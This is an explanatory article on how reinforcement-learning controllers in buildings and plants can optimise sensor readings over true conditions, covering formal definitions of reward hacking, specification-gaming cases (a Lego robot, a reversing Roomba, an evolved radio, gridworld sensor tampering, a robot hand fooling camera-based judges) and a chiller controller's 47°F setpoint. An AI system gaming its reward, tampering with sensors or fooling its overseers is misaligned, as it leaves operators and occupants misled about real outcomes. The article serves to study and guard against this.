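# How reinforcement-learning controllers in buildings and industrial plants come to optimise sensor readings instead of true conditions

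## What the controller measures and what the plant needs

In reinforcement learning (RL), a computer program learns by trial and error which actions bring the highest total reward. The reward is a number that the designers compute after each action. Engineers have applied RL to heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) and to other industrial plant, mostly to save energy. Space cooling alone uses about a tenth of the world's electricity, according to *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022). The paper describes live trials that DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane ran at two sites.

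An RL controller observes rooms and machines only through sensors, and its reward is calculated from the sensor readings. An action that improves the readings therefore raises the reward even if it leaves the rooms unchanged. AI researchers call the general problem reward hacking and often treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, which *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives in its usual form: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

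### The control loop

A large building's climate is controlled in layers. At the lowest level, simple feedback loops compare a sensor reading with a setpoint (a target value, such as a water temperature) and adjust a valve or fan speed until the two match. Above them, the building management system (BMS) collects readings, sends out setpoints and runs safety checks. In most chiller plants, which make cold water for air conditioning, fixed rules called the sequence of operations determine which machines run and at what setpoints.

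*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) lists four ways to add a learning controller to this arrangement. The learning controller can tune an existing feedback loop, replace the loop, work with a controller that plans from a physical model, or issue setpoints for lower-level controllers to follow. The sensors, valves and pipes stay the same in all four cases.

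Every five minutes, Luo and colleagues' controller took in 50 measurements, which the team had picked from 176, and chose 12 settings, including the chillers' water temperatures and the number of pumps to run. The BMS checked the settings and could change them before passing them on. If the controller broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount, the fixed rules took over again. Operators could also switch it off by hand.

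Other designs vary in how much the controller can change. *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (Boitel and Zhang, 2026) describes a controller that can only nudge a thermostat setpoint within a comfortable range, and that was tested only in simulation. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a hotel controller that directly sets the position of each cooling valve, from closed to fully open. It has so far run only in shadow mode, in which the system logs the controller's commands but does not carry them out.

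### Reward, policy and learning

A typical reward combines an energy penalty and a comfort penalty. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026), the comfort penalty is zero for any zone between 20 and 26 °C and grows by the same amount for every degree outside that range. A weight between 0 and 1 sets how much comfort counts relative to energy. Humidity and air movement also affect how warm people feel, but the testbed had no sensors for them, so a muggy room at 25 °C gets the same comfort penalty as a dry one.

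Luo and colleagues set the reward to the negative of the plant's energy use over five minutes and handled comfort through limits. Of these, 59 were limits on the controller's own actions, such as a maximum setpoint, which it could always respect. The other 24, known as observation constraints, were limits on future readings, and the controller could only predict whether it would respect them. A misleading sensor can therefore do harm through the limits even where it plays no part in the reward.

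The policy is the rule that turns readings into actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards over time, usually with a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that shrinks rewards more the later they come. Ali and colleagues use 0.98 per five-minute step, so a penalty that comes days later hardly counts.

A frozen controller keeps the policy it had on the day of installation. Online learning keeps updating the policy with data from the plant. Luo and colleagues retrained their policy daily, and Ali and colleagues designed theirs to learn each night. A frozen controller can still adapt its behaviour. Boitel and Zhang's policy keeps a memory of recent measurements and uses it to infer features of the building that no sensor measures, so it can adapt to a new building while the policy itself stays fixed.

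### The reading equation

A short equation holds most of the problem:

y = h(x, a) + b

- x is the true condition, the physical state that the operator cares about, such as the air temperature where people sit.
- a is the action: a setpoint, a valve position, the number of pumps running.
- y is the reading, the number that the sensor reports.
- h describes how the true condition and the action together produce the temperature (or pressure, or flow) at the spot where the sensor sits.
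- b is the calibration error, the amount by which the sensor misreports what reaches it. Sensor drift is a slow change in b.

Luo and colleagues encountered both terms on real equipment. When a single chiller was running, the thermometer at its outlet should have agreed with the one in the common pipe downstream. The two often disagreed, and the chiller readings jumped after a recalibration, which is an example of b. The team also noted that even perfectly calibrated thermometers might differ because they sat at slightly different places in the pipework, a difference that belongs to h.

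The controller maximises the expected value of

r(y₀, a₀) + γ r(y₁, a₁) + γ² r(y₂, a₂) + …

where r is the reward and the small numbers count time steps. The operator wants a high J(x, a), the real worth of the plant's condition and of what it took to produce it. The true condition x appears nowhere in the controller's sum. Nor does anyone usually write J down in full. Facility managers could easily tell Luo's team whether a given situation was unacceptable, but they found it very hard to list every unacceptable situation in advance.

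A thermostat reading can differ from the temperature at a desk even when the thermostat works correctly. Suppose a room receives a fixed supply of cold air through two outlets, one above the desk and one beside the thermostat, and a is the share that goes to the thermostat's outlet. As a rises, the desk gets less cold air, and its temperature settles at x = 24 + 2a degrees. The stream past the thermostat makes the reading, y, 5a degrees cooler than the desk, so with no calibration error, y = 24 − 3a. Let the reward be highest when y is 22. At a = 0, the desk and the reading are both at 24. At a = ⅔, the reading is 22 and the reward is at its maximum, but the desk has warmed to 25.3.

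### Three conditions for exploitation

A controller exploits a reading when it learns to change its behaviour in a way that raises the measured reward while the true outcome does not improve or gets worse. The term does not imply intent. The controller can learn this from a record in which some actions were followed by higher measured rewards than others, without any representation of the desk.

A controller can learn to optimise the reading instead of the true condition only if the two can differ, the controller can take some action that makes them differ, and the learning process finds that action. In the invented room, a controller that could change only the total flow of cold air could not cool the thermostat by diverting cold air from the desk.

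The last condition is harder to meet than it may seem. Luo and colleagues began with logs from the fixed rules, which had chosen much the same settings day after day. A model trained on those logs often made no use of the actions and predicted energy use from the other measurements alone. A controller that relies on such a model is unlikely to find real savings or a gap between sensor readings and true conditions. The team's remedies included training only on data from the learning controller's own operation, during which it tried promising but uncertain actions about 5% of the time. Changes like these help a controller find real improvements, but they also let it find improvements that exist only in the sensor readings.

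### Following a sensor, using a gap, altering a sensor

An ordinary thermostat loop can hold a room at the wrong temperature for years without exploiting the sensor's error. Most of these loops use proportional-integral control, which keeps adjusting the valve as long as the reading differs from the setpoint. If the setpoint is 22 and the sensor reads one degree low (b = −1), the loop will settle with the room at 23. Better tuning only holds the room closer to 23. This is passive following, and a learning controller can do it too.

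In the two-outlet room, by contrast, the optimisation itself creates the gap between the sensor reading and the true condition, and this raises the controller's reward. Even when every sensor is correct, the reward formula may not match the intended goal. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built a small simulated boat race in which the program earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. They meant the program to complete laps, but it can earn just as many points by moving back and forth over a single arrow.

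The same suite includes an environment where a program can alter its own sensor. The program earns reward for the number of tomato plants that look watered, and one grid cell holds a bucket that makes every plant look watered when the program has it over its head. A building controller would do the equivalent if it changed a sensor's calibration value or overwrote the sensor's logged readings. Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms on the suite's environments. Both learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but in the environments with a flawed reward, both did poorly on the hidden scores that recorded what the designers wanted.

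The border between using a gap and altering a sensor is not sharp. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) treats tampering as a special case of reward hacking and calls the usual distinction somewhat imprecise. Blowing cold air over a thermostat is close to the border, but it counts as using a gap because the thermostat correctly measures the air that reaches it and nothing has interfered with the device or its data. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. Recalibration fixes passive following but not the two-outlet room, where someone would have to move the thermostat or change the reward. Tampering calls for restrictions on what the controller can write to.

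### Formal definitions of reward hacking

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Let P(π) be the total proxy reward that a policy π can expect, and T(π) the total true reward. The two rewards are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, meaning that there are policies π and π′ such that P(π) < P(π′) while T(π) > T(π′). Their example is a robot whose owner wants the attic, bedroom and kitchen cleaned and values each equally. If only the attic earns proxy reward, the rewards are hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would value more. If the attic and bedroom both earn proxy reward, no pair of policies is ranked in opposite orders.

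Skalse and colleagues proved that, when policies may choose at random among their actions, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them never varies or both rank all policies identically. Almost any reward that a building could compute from its sensors would therefore count as hackable. The label means that some change of policy would raise the measured reward while lowering the true one, but it does not predict whether learning will make that change.

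Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking relative to a base policy, an existing way of operating. A measure is a reasonable proxy only if it correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy produces. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to less true reward than the base policy earned. In one of their simulations, of road traffic, average speed is a fair stand-in for short commutes as long as cars drive in the usual way, but not when a learning system maximises speed. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the earlier one. The definition suits buildings well because a thermostat may have tracked comfort for years under the old controller, but that record covers only the conditions the old controller created.

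Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that the base policy can be chosen freely. A controller may do worse than an excellent base policy and still do good, and a single point of comparison cannot show how much worse an outcome is. They draw the line between benefit and harm at the value that would have resulted if nobody had deployed the agent. The objection is much weaker in an existing building, where the old rules would keep running without the learning controller, so the two baselines are the same. This does not apply to a new building, which has no old rules to fall back on.

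Exploitation, as defined above, is slightly broader than hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it. It also includes a controller that raises its comfort score without changing the temperature at the desks.

### Four grades of evidence

Ali and colleagues label their claims as established by earlier work, measured on a real site, simulated, or only proposed. Evidence about sensor exploitation needs similar labels, because similar-sounding cases can support very different conclusions.

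The strongest grade of evidence is observation on hardware, where a learning controller moved real equipment and someone recorded the result. Luo and colleagues' trials belong here, with energy savings of about 9% and 13%, though *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that they were two field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout. Even on hardware, a claim about x needs a measurement that does not depend on the sensor in question. Shadow mode falls short of this grade because the controller's commands are logged but not executed, so their effect on the rooms cannot be observed.

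In simulation, x is known exactly, so any gap is easy to see. But whoever wrote the simulator also decided how the sensors behave, and many simulators give the controller the true temperature, with no h or b.

A constructed example, such as the two-outlet room, shows that something can happen but not how often it does. The boat race and the tomato garden belong partly to this grade of evidence and partly to another, because Leike and colleagues included the flaw on purpose but real learning algorithms then trained on it.

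The last grade is precedent from a plant without a learning controller, where wrong or badly placed sensors misled human operators or fixed rules. Such cases show that readings in working equipment do differ from true conditions, sometimes badly, but not whether a learning controller would have found and exploited the difference.

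## Small robots and a circuit that found gaps in their measurements

Most reported cases of a learning program exploiting a flawed reward come from video games and simulations. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the title phrase for any behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". By then they had gathered around 60 examples from older lists and other researchers in a spreadsheet, *Specification Gaming Examples*, which gives each case a few lines and a link to its source. Only a handful of entries involve physical equipment, among them a Lego robot, a robot vacuum cleaner and an electronic circuit. All three behaviours were reportedly observed on hardware, but some are much better documented than others.

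The collection records failures that have happened, but it can't be used to estimate how common they are, because nobody submits projects in which the reward worked.

### The Lego robot that reversed

Peter Vamplew described the first case in a 2004 paper, *Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning*. Mindstorms was Lego's line of programmable robot kits. His robot could only turn left, turn right or move forward. It earned reward for staying on a track and was meant to follow the track, including its bends. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, which credits Vamplew for the entry, the robot learned to reverse along a straight section by alternating left and right turns, instead of going forward round a curve.

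None of the three actions drives the robot straight backwards, but it can still reverse by alternating left and right turns if it makes each turn by running one wheel backwards while the other stands still. For example, if the wheels are 12 cm apart and each turn is 10 degrees (both figures are invented), one left turn and one right turn leave the robot facing its original direction, about 2 cm further back. It can repeat these turns to move back down the straight, then use the forward action to go up it again.

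The reading showed whether the robot was on the track, while the true condition was its progress along the track. By alternating its turns, the robot stayed on the track without making progress. Nothing in the account suggests that the sensing was wrong, so this case resembles the boat race in Leike and colleagues' simulations more than it resembles a misplaced thermostat. If the robot could only have gone forward, staying on the track would have been a good proxy for following it. A line-following robot is most likely to lose the line and its reward at a bend, and it can avoid that risk by shuttling up and down a straight.

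A reward based on the robot's position along the track would have removed the incentive, but it requires measuring position, and a sensor that only distinguishes track from floor gives the same reading at both ends of the straight. Rewarding only forward moves would have been easier to set up but less effective, since the robot could still back up without reward and then earn more by driving over the same stretch again.

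### The Roomba with no rear bumper

The second case rests on a Twitter post by a hobbyist using the name Custard Smingleigh. The number in the post's address corresponds to 8 November 2018. The hobbyist described connecting a neural network to a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that detects obstacles by bumping into them. The hobbyist wanted it to move around without hitting things, and so rewarded speed and penalised contact with the bumper sensors. According to the post, the Roomba "learnt to drive backwards, because there are no bumpers on the back."

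*Specification Gaming Examples* quotes the post in full and credits a Tumblr blog that had shared it. The entry has no video, and the post does not give the learning algorithm, the training time, the number of trials or how often the Roomba hit things in reverse. This informal report by one pseudonymous person is plausible because the mechanism is simple and needs no unusual equipment, but it is weaker evidence than a documented experiment.

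The sensor measured contact at the front bumper, but the true condition was whether the machine was hitting things. Driving backwards made the two differ. In the reading equation, x is the number of collisions per minute. The bumper registers roughly x when the machine drives forward, but zero when it drives backwards, whatever x is. The sensor works correctly in both directions (b = 0), so the whole gap comes from its position, as in the room with two air outlets.

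The post gives no formula for the reward, but the simplest version would be

R = v − c·k

where v is speed, k is the number of bumper contacts per minute and c is the weight of the penalty. A Roomba driving forward has to trade one term against the other: it can go fast and hit things, or slow down and avoid them. In reverse it can run at full speed with k at zero. A designer who noticed that the machine was still hitting furniture might well raise c. That would make matters worse, since a heavier penalty lowers the score for driving forward and leaves the score for reversing as it was. The remedies that would work are a rear bumper or a control program without a reverse action.

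### The circuit that worked as a radio

The third case is the best documented, though it involved no reinforcement learning. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an evolutionary search for circuits. A computer builds many candidate circuits, scores each one, and produces the next generation mainly by recombining the high scorers. The search has no policy that responds to readings and no reward that accumulates over a sequence of actions, but like RL it favours whatever scores well on a measurement taken from real hardware.

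Layzell had built a circuit board on which a PC could wire up components in any arrangement by setting programmable switches. This experiment used ten transistors. The goal was to make an oscillator, a circuit that generates a steady alternating signal, with a frequency of 25 kHz. Engineers normally set the timing of such a circuit with a capacitor, but Layzell wanted to do without one because large capacitors are difficult to put on a chip.

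A converter between the circuit and the PC turned the frequency of any signal above 10 millivolts into a voltage. After a pause of 5 milliseconds to let the converter settle, the PC took 20 samples at intervals of 100 microseconds and calculated a score:

- F = a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|), if f is above 60 Hz
- F = a, if f is 60 Hz or below

Here a is the average amplitude (strength) of the output, f is its average frequency, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies among the samples, and k is a scaling constant. The last bracket is largest when f equals the 25 kHz target. The ratio f_min / f_max equals 1 only if every sample has the same frequency.

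The term a at the front rewarded a strong output even if it was just noise. Layzell included it because transistors wired together at random almost never oscillate, so preliminary experiments that scored only genuine oscillation had failed. Krakovna and colleagues discuss this practice as reward shaping, the use of interim rewards to make a hard task easier to learn, and warn that it can change which behaviour scores best. Layzell set the threshold at 60 Hz so that the converter would not register hum from British mains electricity, which alternates at 50 Hz, as oscillation.

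Ten of the 20 runs succeeded, producing oscillators within 1% of the target frequency and with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. According to Bird and Layzell, these were the first oscillators evolved directly in hardware to reach their target. Some other circuits also scored highly, but an oscilloscope showed that they were not oscillating stably. Their outputs were weak, around 10 to 50 millivolts, and the frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from PCs in the laboratory. The signals were steady enough to earn a good score over the 2-millisecond sampling period, which is only 50 cycles at 25 kHz.

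A radio needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The circuit board's copper tracks served as the aerial and were connected to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close, and it stayed up until the person moved away or was earthed. This test supports the claim that the input drew almost no current, but it does not identify the signal that the circuits received. Bird and Layzell observed directly that the circuits failed to oscillate, but they inferred the radio explanation and introduce it with "it seems".

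The reading was the score, which combined amplitude and apparent frequency over those 2 milliseconds. The true condition was whether the circuit itself generated a steady 25 kHz signal. The switch settings that joined the board's copper tracks to the transistors made the reading diverge from the true condition. The collection reduces the case to one sentence, in which the search was supposed to make an oscillator and made a radio instead, and omits the ten runs that met the goal. The entry for Vamplew's robot is just as short and warrants the same caution.

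Several circuits depended on their surroundings in other ways. In earlier experiments, some worked only while the oscilloscope was plugged in, because they used it as a path to earth. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. These circuits did what Layzell wanted as long as the laboratory stayed the same, so they are examples of fragility rather than exploitation. But they show that a second instrument, added as a check, can become part of the system under test.

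Bird and Layzell were studying how new kinds of sensor arise, so they did not regard the radio as a failure. They argue that a simulation could not have produced it, because whoever writes a simulation must decide beforehand which parts of the environment can affect the device. Even their simulation of the working oscillators, which included all the stray capacitance they expected in the physical circuit, failed to oscillate. The argument also applies to simulators of buildings that leave out sensor placement and calibration error. A controller cannot learn to exploit a measurement gap that the simulator leaves out, so a clean result in simulation is no evidence that it won't exploit one in a real room.

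### Why someone noticed

An observer could see Vamplew's robot going backwards instead of taking the bend, and could see which way the Roomba was facing. Checking the circuit required an oscilloscope, which showed the signal itself and did not depend on the converter that supplied the score. The intended result in all three cases can also be stated in one sentence, so nobody had to argue about whether the machine had achieved it.

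Operators can directly observe much less in a cooling plant. The true conditions are temperatures and flows inside pipes and across many rooms, and operators know them largely through the same sensors that the controller uses. The weather and the number of people in the building change from day to day, so it is hard to tell whether the controller caused a shift in the readings.

Watching a program helps only if the observer does not depend on the same measurement as the program. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was rewarded when people judged that it had grasped an object. It learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on camera. An operator who checks a controller's work using the controller's own sensor readings is in a similar position to those judges.

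The same difficulty skews the collection towards failures that are easy to see and amusing to describe. None of the entries concerns a building or an industrial plant, but this is only weak evidence that plants are safe from the problem, because a controller that exploited a badly placed sensor might appear from the control room to be running well.

### Limits of the comparison with industrial controllers

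Bird and Layzell name three properties that let selection turn their circuit into a new sensor. The device operated in the physical world, its components had no fixed roles, and the components responded to many kinds of stimulus. A plant controller has the first property. It mostly lacks the second, because a water temperature setpoint can only set water temperature and the controller cannot rewire a pump as something else. The evolved radio is therefore poor evidence about what an industrial controller could discover. The Roomba is a closer comparison, since it had an ordinary sensor in an ordinary place and a single action that the sensor did not cover.

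The small machines could also make mistakes without much harm: a Roomba could hit a wall repeatedly, and a bad circuit wasted only a few milliseconds. In Luo and colleagues' trials, the building management system could overrule the controller, which seldom tried uncertain actions. Such restrictions make a controller less likely to find a gap in its measurements as it learns. The three small-machine cases don't show how much less likely, because none of those machines worked under similar restrictions.

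However, a short list of permitted actions is not enough by itself. Vamplew's Lego robot had only three, none of them reverse, but it reversed anyway by combining left and right turns. A safety system that checked each command separately would have allowed every turn. The robot example doesn't show whether the settings of a real plant can combine in a comparable way, which depends on the plant. Krakovna and colleagues add that a better learning algorithm may find an intricate solution that a poorer one would miss, so restrictions that worked with one controller might not work with its successor.

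The machines also had no fixed rules like those that took over in Luo and colleagues' plant when the controller broke a limit by too much. How well such rules protect a system depends on what triggers them. For example, a rule that stopped the Roomba after too many bumper contacts would never have stopped it while it was driving backwards.

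## A chiller plant with two thermometers that disagreed

In trials on two working chiller plants, Luo and colleagues' controller, BCOOLER, learned to give a chiller a setpoint 2°F above the limit for the water leaving the plant. The team describes this as a success, because the chiller's own thermometer read too high and the controller had learned to allow for it. But the readings would have been the same if the thermometer measuring the water leaving the plant had read too low, and then the water would have been warmer than the building's managers allowed.

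The team observed the behaviour on hardware, but the true temperature of the water is much less certain.

### How the plant makes cold water

A chiller plant moves heat out of a building through two loops of water, which exchange heat but don't mix. In the chilled-water loop, water runs through coils in the building, absorbs heat from the warm air that fans blow across them, and returns to the plant warmer. The condenser loop carries the heat to cooling towers outside, where some of the water evaporates and cools the rest. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues, 2022), a companion paper on simulating such plants, describes this arrangement.

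The chiller sits between them and works like a large refrigerator. Its refrigerant boils in one vessel, the evaporator, and takes heat from the chilled water. A compressor then raises the refrigerant's pressure so it can release the heat to the condenser water.

Compressors, tower fans and pumps all draw electricity, and a controller can shift work from one to another. Running the tower fans harder makes the condenser water colder, so the compressor does less work. The fixed rules in Luo and colleagues' plant used a single condenser setpoint. BCOOLER chose lower setpoints on average, and these were associated with lower total power.

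Making the chilled water less cold also saves electricity. *CCSM Measures for Central Chiller Plants*, a guide to tuning existing plants, gives a rule of thumb of 1.7% less compressor electricity for each degree Fahrenheit. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *HVAC energy-saving strategies* puts the figure at 2% to 2.5% for recent chillers. But warmer water also makes the coils warmer, so they remove less moisture from the air. *Chiller System Design and Control*, a Trane design manual, says a plant can lose control of humidity this way. It also says that where pumps vary their flow, warmer water can raise pumping energy by more than the chiller saves. An upper limit on the supply temperature protects against at least the humidity problem.

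Each chiller changes its compressor's speed until the temperature at its outlet sensor matches the chiller's setpoint. All the chillers feed a common pipe, which has its own thermometer, the master supply sensor. In BCOOLER's plant, the temperature limit applied to the master sensor, but each chiller adjusted to its own outlet sensor.

### How BCOOLER chose its settings

BCOOLER used ten neural networks to predict the effect of each possible combination of settings. Each network took in 62 numbers, the 50 measurements and the 12 proposed settings, and made 25 predictions. One was the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes. The other 24, one for each observation constraint, were the highest or lowest reading of the relevant sensor during the same period.

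The ten networks had the same design but started from different random weights and saw the training data in different orders. Their predictions therefore tended to agree where data were plentiful and differ where data were scarce. BCOOLER used the average of these predictions, μ, and their standard deviation, σ, which measures how much they differed.

Every five minutes it went through these steps:

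1. Generate up to 100,000 combinations of settings that respect the limits on actions.
2. Predict the energy use and the constrained readings for each combination.
3. Discard any combination for which μ + σ exceeds an upper limit (lower limits work the same way in reverse).
4. Usually, choose the remaining combination with the lowest μ + σ for energy, which favours settings that the networks agree are cheap.
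5. About one time in twenty, pick at random among the remaining combinations, with a preference for those that have a low μ − σ and so might turn out cheaper than expected.

Suppose the limit on the master sensor is 45°F (7.2°C). A combination with a predicted peak of 44.5 and a σ of 0.3 passes, because the sum is 44.8. One with a predicted peak of 44.8 and the same σ fails, because the sum is 45.1, although its average prediction is below the limit. Since warmer water usually costs less, the search tends to settle on a combination just inside the limit.

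The margin σ covers only the networks' uncertainty about the reading. All ten networks learned from the same master sensor, so if that sensor read 2°F low, they would all predict the low figure and could agree closely without revealing the error.

Handwritten rules determined how many chillers ran, partly because a chiller could not switch on and off more than once in two hours. The networks, which the team retrained daily, controlled the remaining settings, including each chiller's water temperature.

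### The two trials

Few learning controllers for buildings are tested in a real building. In a review cited by Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues, Wang and Hong found that only 11% of the studies they examined had applied RL in one. Luo and colleagues presented their results as a poster at a workshop of the 2022 NeurIPS machine learning conference. At least some of their testing took place in 2021, since one of their charts covers 19 July to 1 November of that year.

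The first site was a university plant that cooled several campus buildings. The second was a building with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Each trial lasted three months, and control alternated daily between BCOOLER and Trane's fixed rules, so both ran under roughly the same mix of weather, weekdays and weekends. The team excluded data from the first two hours after each handover, when the previous controller could still be affecting the plant.

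Alternating the two controllers could not by itself make the days equal, so the team also sorted the hours by outside temperature and by cooling load, the amount of heat the plant had to remove. They compared the controllers only during hours in the same temperature band and the same load band, then averaged the differences, weighting each by the time the plant had spent in that pair of bands.

BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than the fixed rules on the campus and about 13% less in the mixed-use building. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gives the same breakdown. The team had tuned the fixed rules beforehand, so the gain over an ordinary, untuned plant might be larger. BCOOLER did best in cool weather and at low loads. On hot days with heavy loads, the equipment ran close to capacity, so BCOOLER had fewer options.

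The savings at one site grew as the trial went on. Luo and colleagues suggest that the networks improved with more data, that software fixes helped, or that autumn weather left more room for savings. They could not separate these causes because the trials were too short to compare different versions of the controller across a range of conditions.

The comparison is good evidence that BCOOLER reduced the plants' electricity use. It is weaker evidence on whether either controller stayed within the limits, because compliance was measured with the plants' own sensors. A sensor error that lasted through the trial would have affected both controllers, but a controller that had learned to run up to the limit could benefit from it more.

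### A setpoint of 47 degrees

In an appendix on improvements that BCOOLER discovered, Luo and colleagues describe periods when it was pushing the master supply temperature up to its limit of 45°F. The chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the master sensor, so when the chiller's setpoint was 45°F, the master sensor read 43°F (6.1°C). BCOOLER learned to use a setpoint of 47°F (8.3°C) instead, which brought the master sensor's reading up to the 45°F limit.

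The team attributes the disagreement to miscalibration and writes that BCOOLER learned to "internally recalibrate" the sensors. The algorithm only learned to predict later master-sensor readings from chiller setpoints, and in its training data those readings were 2°F below the setpoint. Its networks could therefore predict a master reading of 45°F for a setpoint of 47°F. That setpoint met the limit and used less energy than a colder one, so BCOOLER chose it.

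None of these steps estimates which thermometer is accurate. The data would look the same whether the chiller's sensor read 2°F high or the master sensor read 2°F low, and BCOOLER would settle on 47°F either way.

### Which thermometer was right

Let T be the true temperature of the water, and assume for now that both sensors sit in the same water. Write b_c for the calibration error of the chiller's sensor and b_m for that of the master sensor. With the setpoint at 47°F:

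- T + b_c = 47
- T + b_m = 45

Subtracting one line from the other gives b_c − b_m = 2, which is all that the disagreement reveals. The second line gives T = 45 − b_m, so whether the water met the limit depends entirely on the error of the master sensor. Several combinations of errors fit the readings equally well:

| Error of chiller's sensor | Error of master sensor | True water temperature | 45°F limit |
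|---|---|---|---|
| +2°F | 0 | 45°F | Met |
| 0 | −2°F | 47°F | Exceeded by 2°F |
| +1°F | −1°F | 46°F | Exceeded by 1°F |
| +3°F | +1°F | 44°F | Met with 1°F to spare |

The first row is Luo and colleagues' account. The saving is legitimate, because keeping the setpoint at 45°F would have wasted electricity on water colder than required. In the second row, BCOOLER broke the limit, but no violation appeared in the data. The situation in the third row can arise without faulty equipment. CanadaBuys' *Calibration and Maintenance Checks for Recommissioning* (2019), a checklist on the Canadian government's procurement site, allows an error of 1°F either way in each chiller's supply sensor. If the master sensor has the same tolerance, two acceptable sensors can differ by 2°F.

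The best evidence for the first row is the paper's chart of sensor drift, which covers only periods when a single chiller was running. The chiller readings jumped after a recalibration, which suggests that those sensors had drifted and makes the team's account plausible.

It does not settle the matter, though, because Luo and colleagues give no reference temperature for the recalibration. If the technicians adjusted the chiller sensors to match the master sensor, the jump shows only that the two had disagreed. Luo and colleagues also do not say that the recalibrated sensors were the ones involved in the 47°F episode.

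The sensors' slightly different positions in the pipework probably don't explain the disagreement on their own. Chilled water usually warms slightly as it flows through a warm building, so the master sensor on the common pipe should have read slightly higher than the sensor at the chiller's outlet, but it read lower.

Mixing could explain the difference if more than one chiller was running. Equal flows at 47°F and 43°F would give 45°F in the common pipe, with every thermometer correct and the limit met. The drift chart excludes such periods, but the account of the 47°F setpoint omits how many chillers were on. ASHRAE (2021), an engineering society that publishes guidelines for building systems, likewise has a fault-detection rule that compares chiller and common-pipe sensors only when one chiller is enabled.

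The plant's existing data could have helped show which sensor was wrong. One of the two sites had three chillers. If each chiller's sensor had read 2°F above the master sensor when that chiller ran alone, the master sensor would have been more likely to be wrong, since three separate instruments rarely drift by the same amount in the same direction. If only one chiller's sensor had disagreed, that sensor would probably have been the faulty one. Luo and colleagues do not report such a comparison, and their paper does not establish which sensor was accurate.

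### Whether this would count as exploitation

If the master sensor was right, BCOOLER improved the plant without exploiting a sensor error. If the master sensor read low, the case comes close to the definition, because a learned change raised the measured reward and pushed the water past a limit the managers cared about. The electricity saving would still have been real, so whether the overall outcome got worse would depend on how much harm 2°F did in the building.

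Even then, the mechanism differs from that of the Roomba, which drove backwards and so had collisions that its bumper did not register. Raising the chiller's setpoint raised the water temperature and both readings together, leaving the 2°F difference between the sensors unchanged. An ordinary feedback rule that raised the setpoint until the master sensor read 45°F would have reached the same setpoint. The episode is therefore closer to a controller passively following a bad sensor, with an energy reward that favours going all the way to the limit.

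That reward also affects which errors people notice. When the constraints on BCOOLER were too tight, it sometimes had no permitted settings left or could not copy a choice made by the fixed rules. Luo and colleagues investigated those cases with Trane and relaxed the limits. A sensor error that loosens a limit causes neither problem. The controller finds more permitted settings and the energy figures improve, so people have less reason to investigate.

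### Comfort and the size of the savings

Luo and colleagues report that BCOOLER maintained the same comfort as the fixed rules "by respecting the constraints set by the building managers". It met most constraints about as often as the fixed rules. But these constraints are limits on sensor readings, so the comfort claim depends on the sensors being accurate and on the limits covering what occupants care about. They report no survey of occupants.

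Room temperatures might not have revealed water that was 2°F too warm. Valves at the cooling coils can open further to let more water through, which may keep a room at its setpoint while the air becomes more humid. BCOOLER's reward counted only energy used in the chiller plant, so it left out any extra energy used by the fans that move air through the building.

By the two rules of thumb, raising the water temperature by 2°F saves roughly 3.4% to 5% of compressor electricity. Compressors are only part of a plant, so the effect on total plant energy would be smaller. Even using the 47°F setpoint throughout a trial would not by itself account for savings of 9% or 13%. Luo and colleagues mention only "instances" of the behaviour and do not say how much energy it saved.

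A faulty master sensor could also have affected the comparison. ASHRAE calculates a plant's cooling load from the water flow and the difference between the return and supply temperatures. If the team calculated load this way with a supply sensor that read 2°F low, every result would have been too high. The error would have been proportionally greater on days with warmer supply water, when the true temperature difference was smaller.

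In an invented example, water returns at 57°F under both controllers. The fixed rules supply it at 45°F and BCOOLER at 47°F, so the true differences are 12 and 10 degrees. The faulty sensor raises these to 14 and 12, overstating the load by about 17% under the fixed rules and 20% under BCOOLER. At the same apparent load, BCOOLER would then have provided nearly 3% less cooling, and some of that difference would have counted in its favour in the comparison.

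### The measurement that would have decided it

Someone could have answered the question by placing a calibrated thermometer beside the master sensor in the common pipe while the chiller ran at 47°F. A reading of 45°F would have supported Luo and colleagues' account, and 47°F would have shown that the plant was over its limit. The thermometer would have needed to be accurate to well under a degree.

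Calibrating sensors is ordinary maintenance. Energy Code Ace's *13.52 Sensor Calibration*, which gives guidance on California's building energy code, calls for on-site calibration of field-installed control sensors even if they came with a certificate. Errors can enter after the sensor, through the transmitter, signal conversion or electrical noise. The guide adds that checking a single operating point is typically enough when the measured range does not vary much, as would be true of chilled water.

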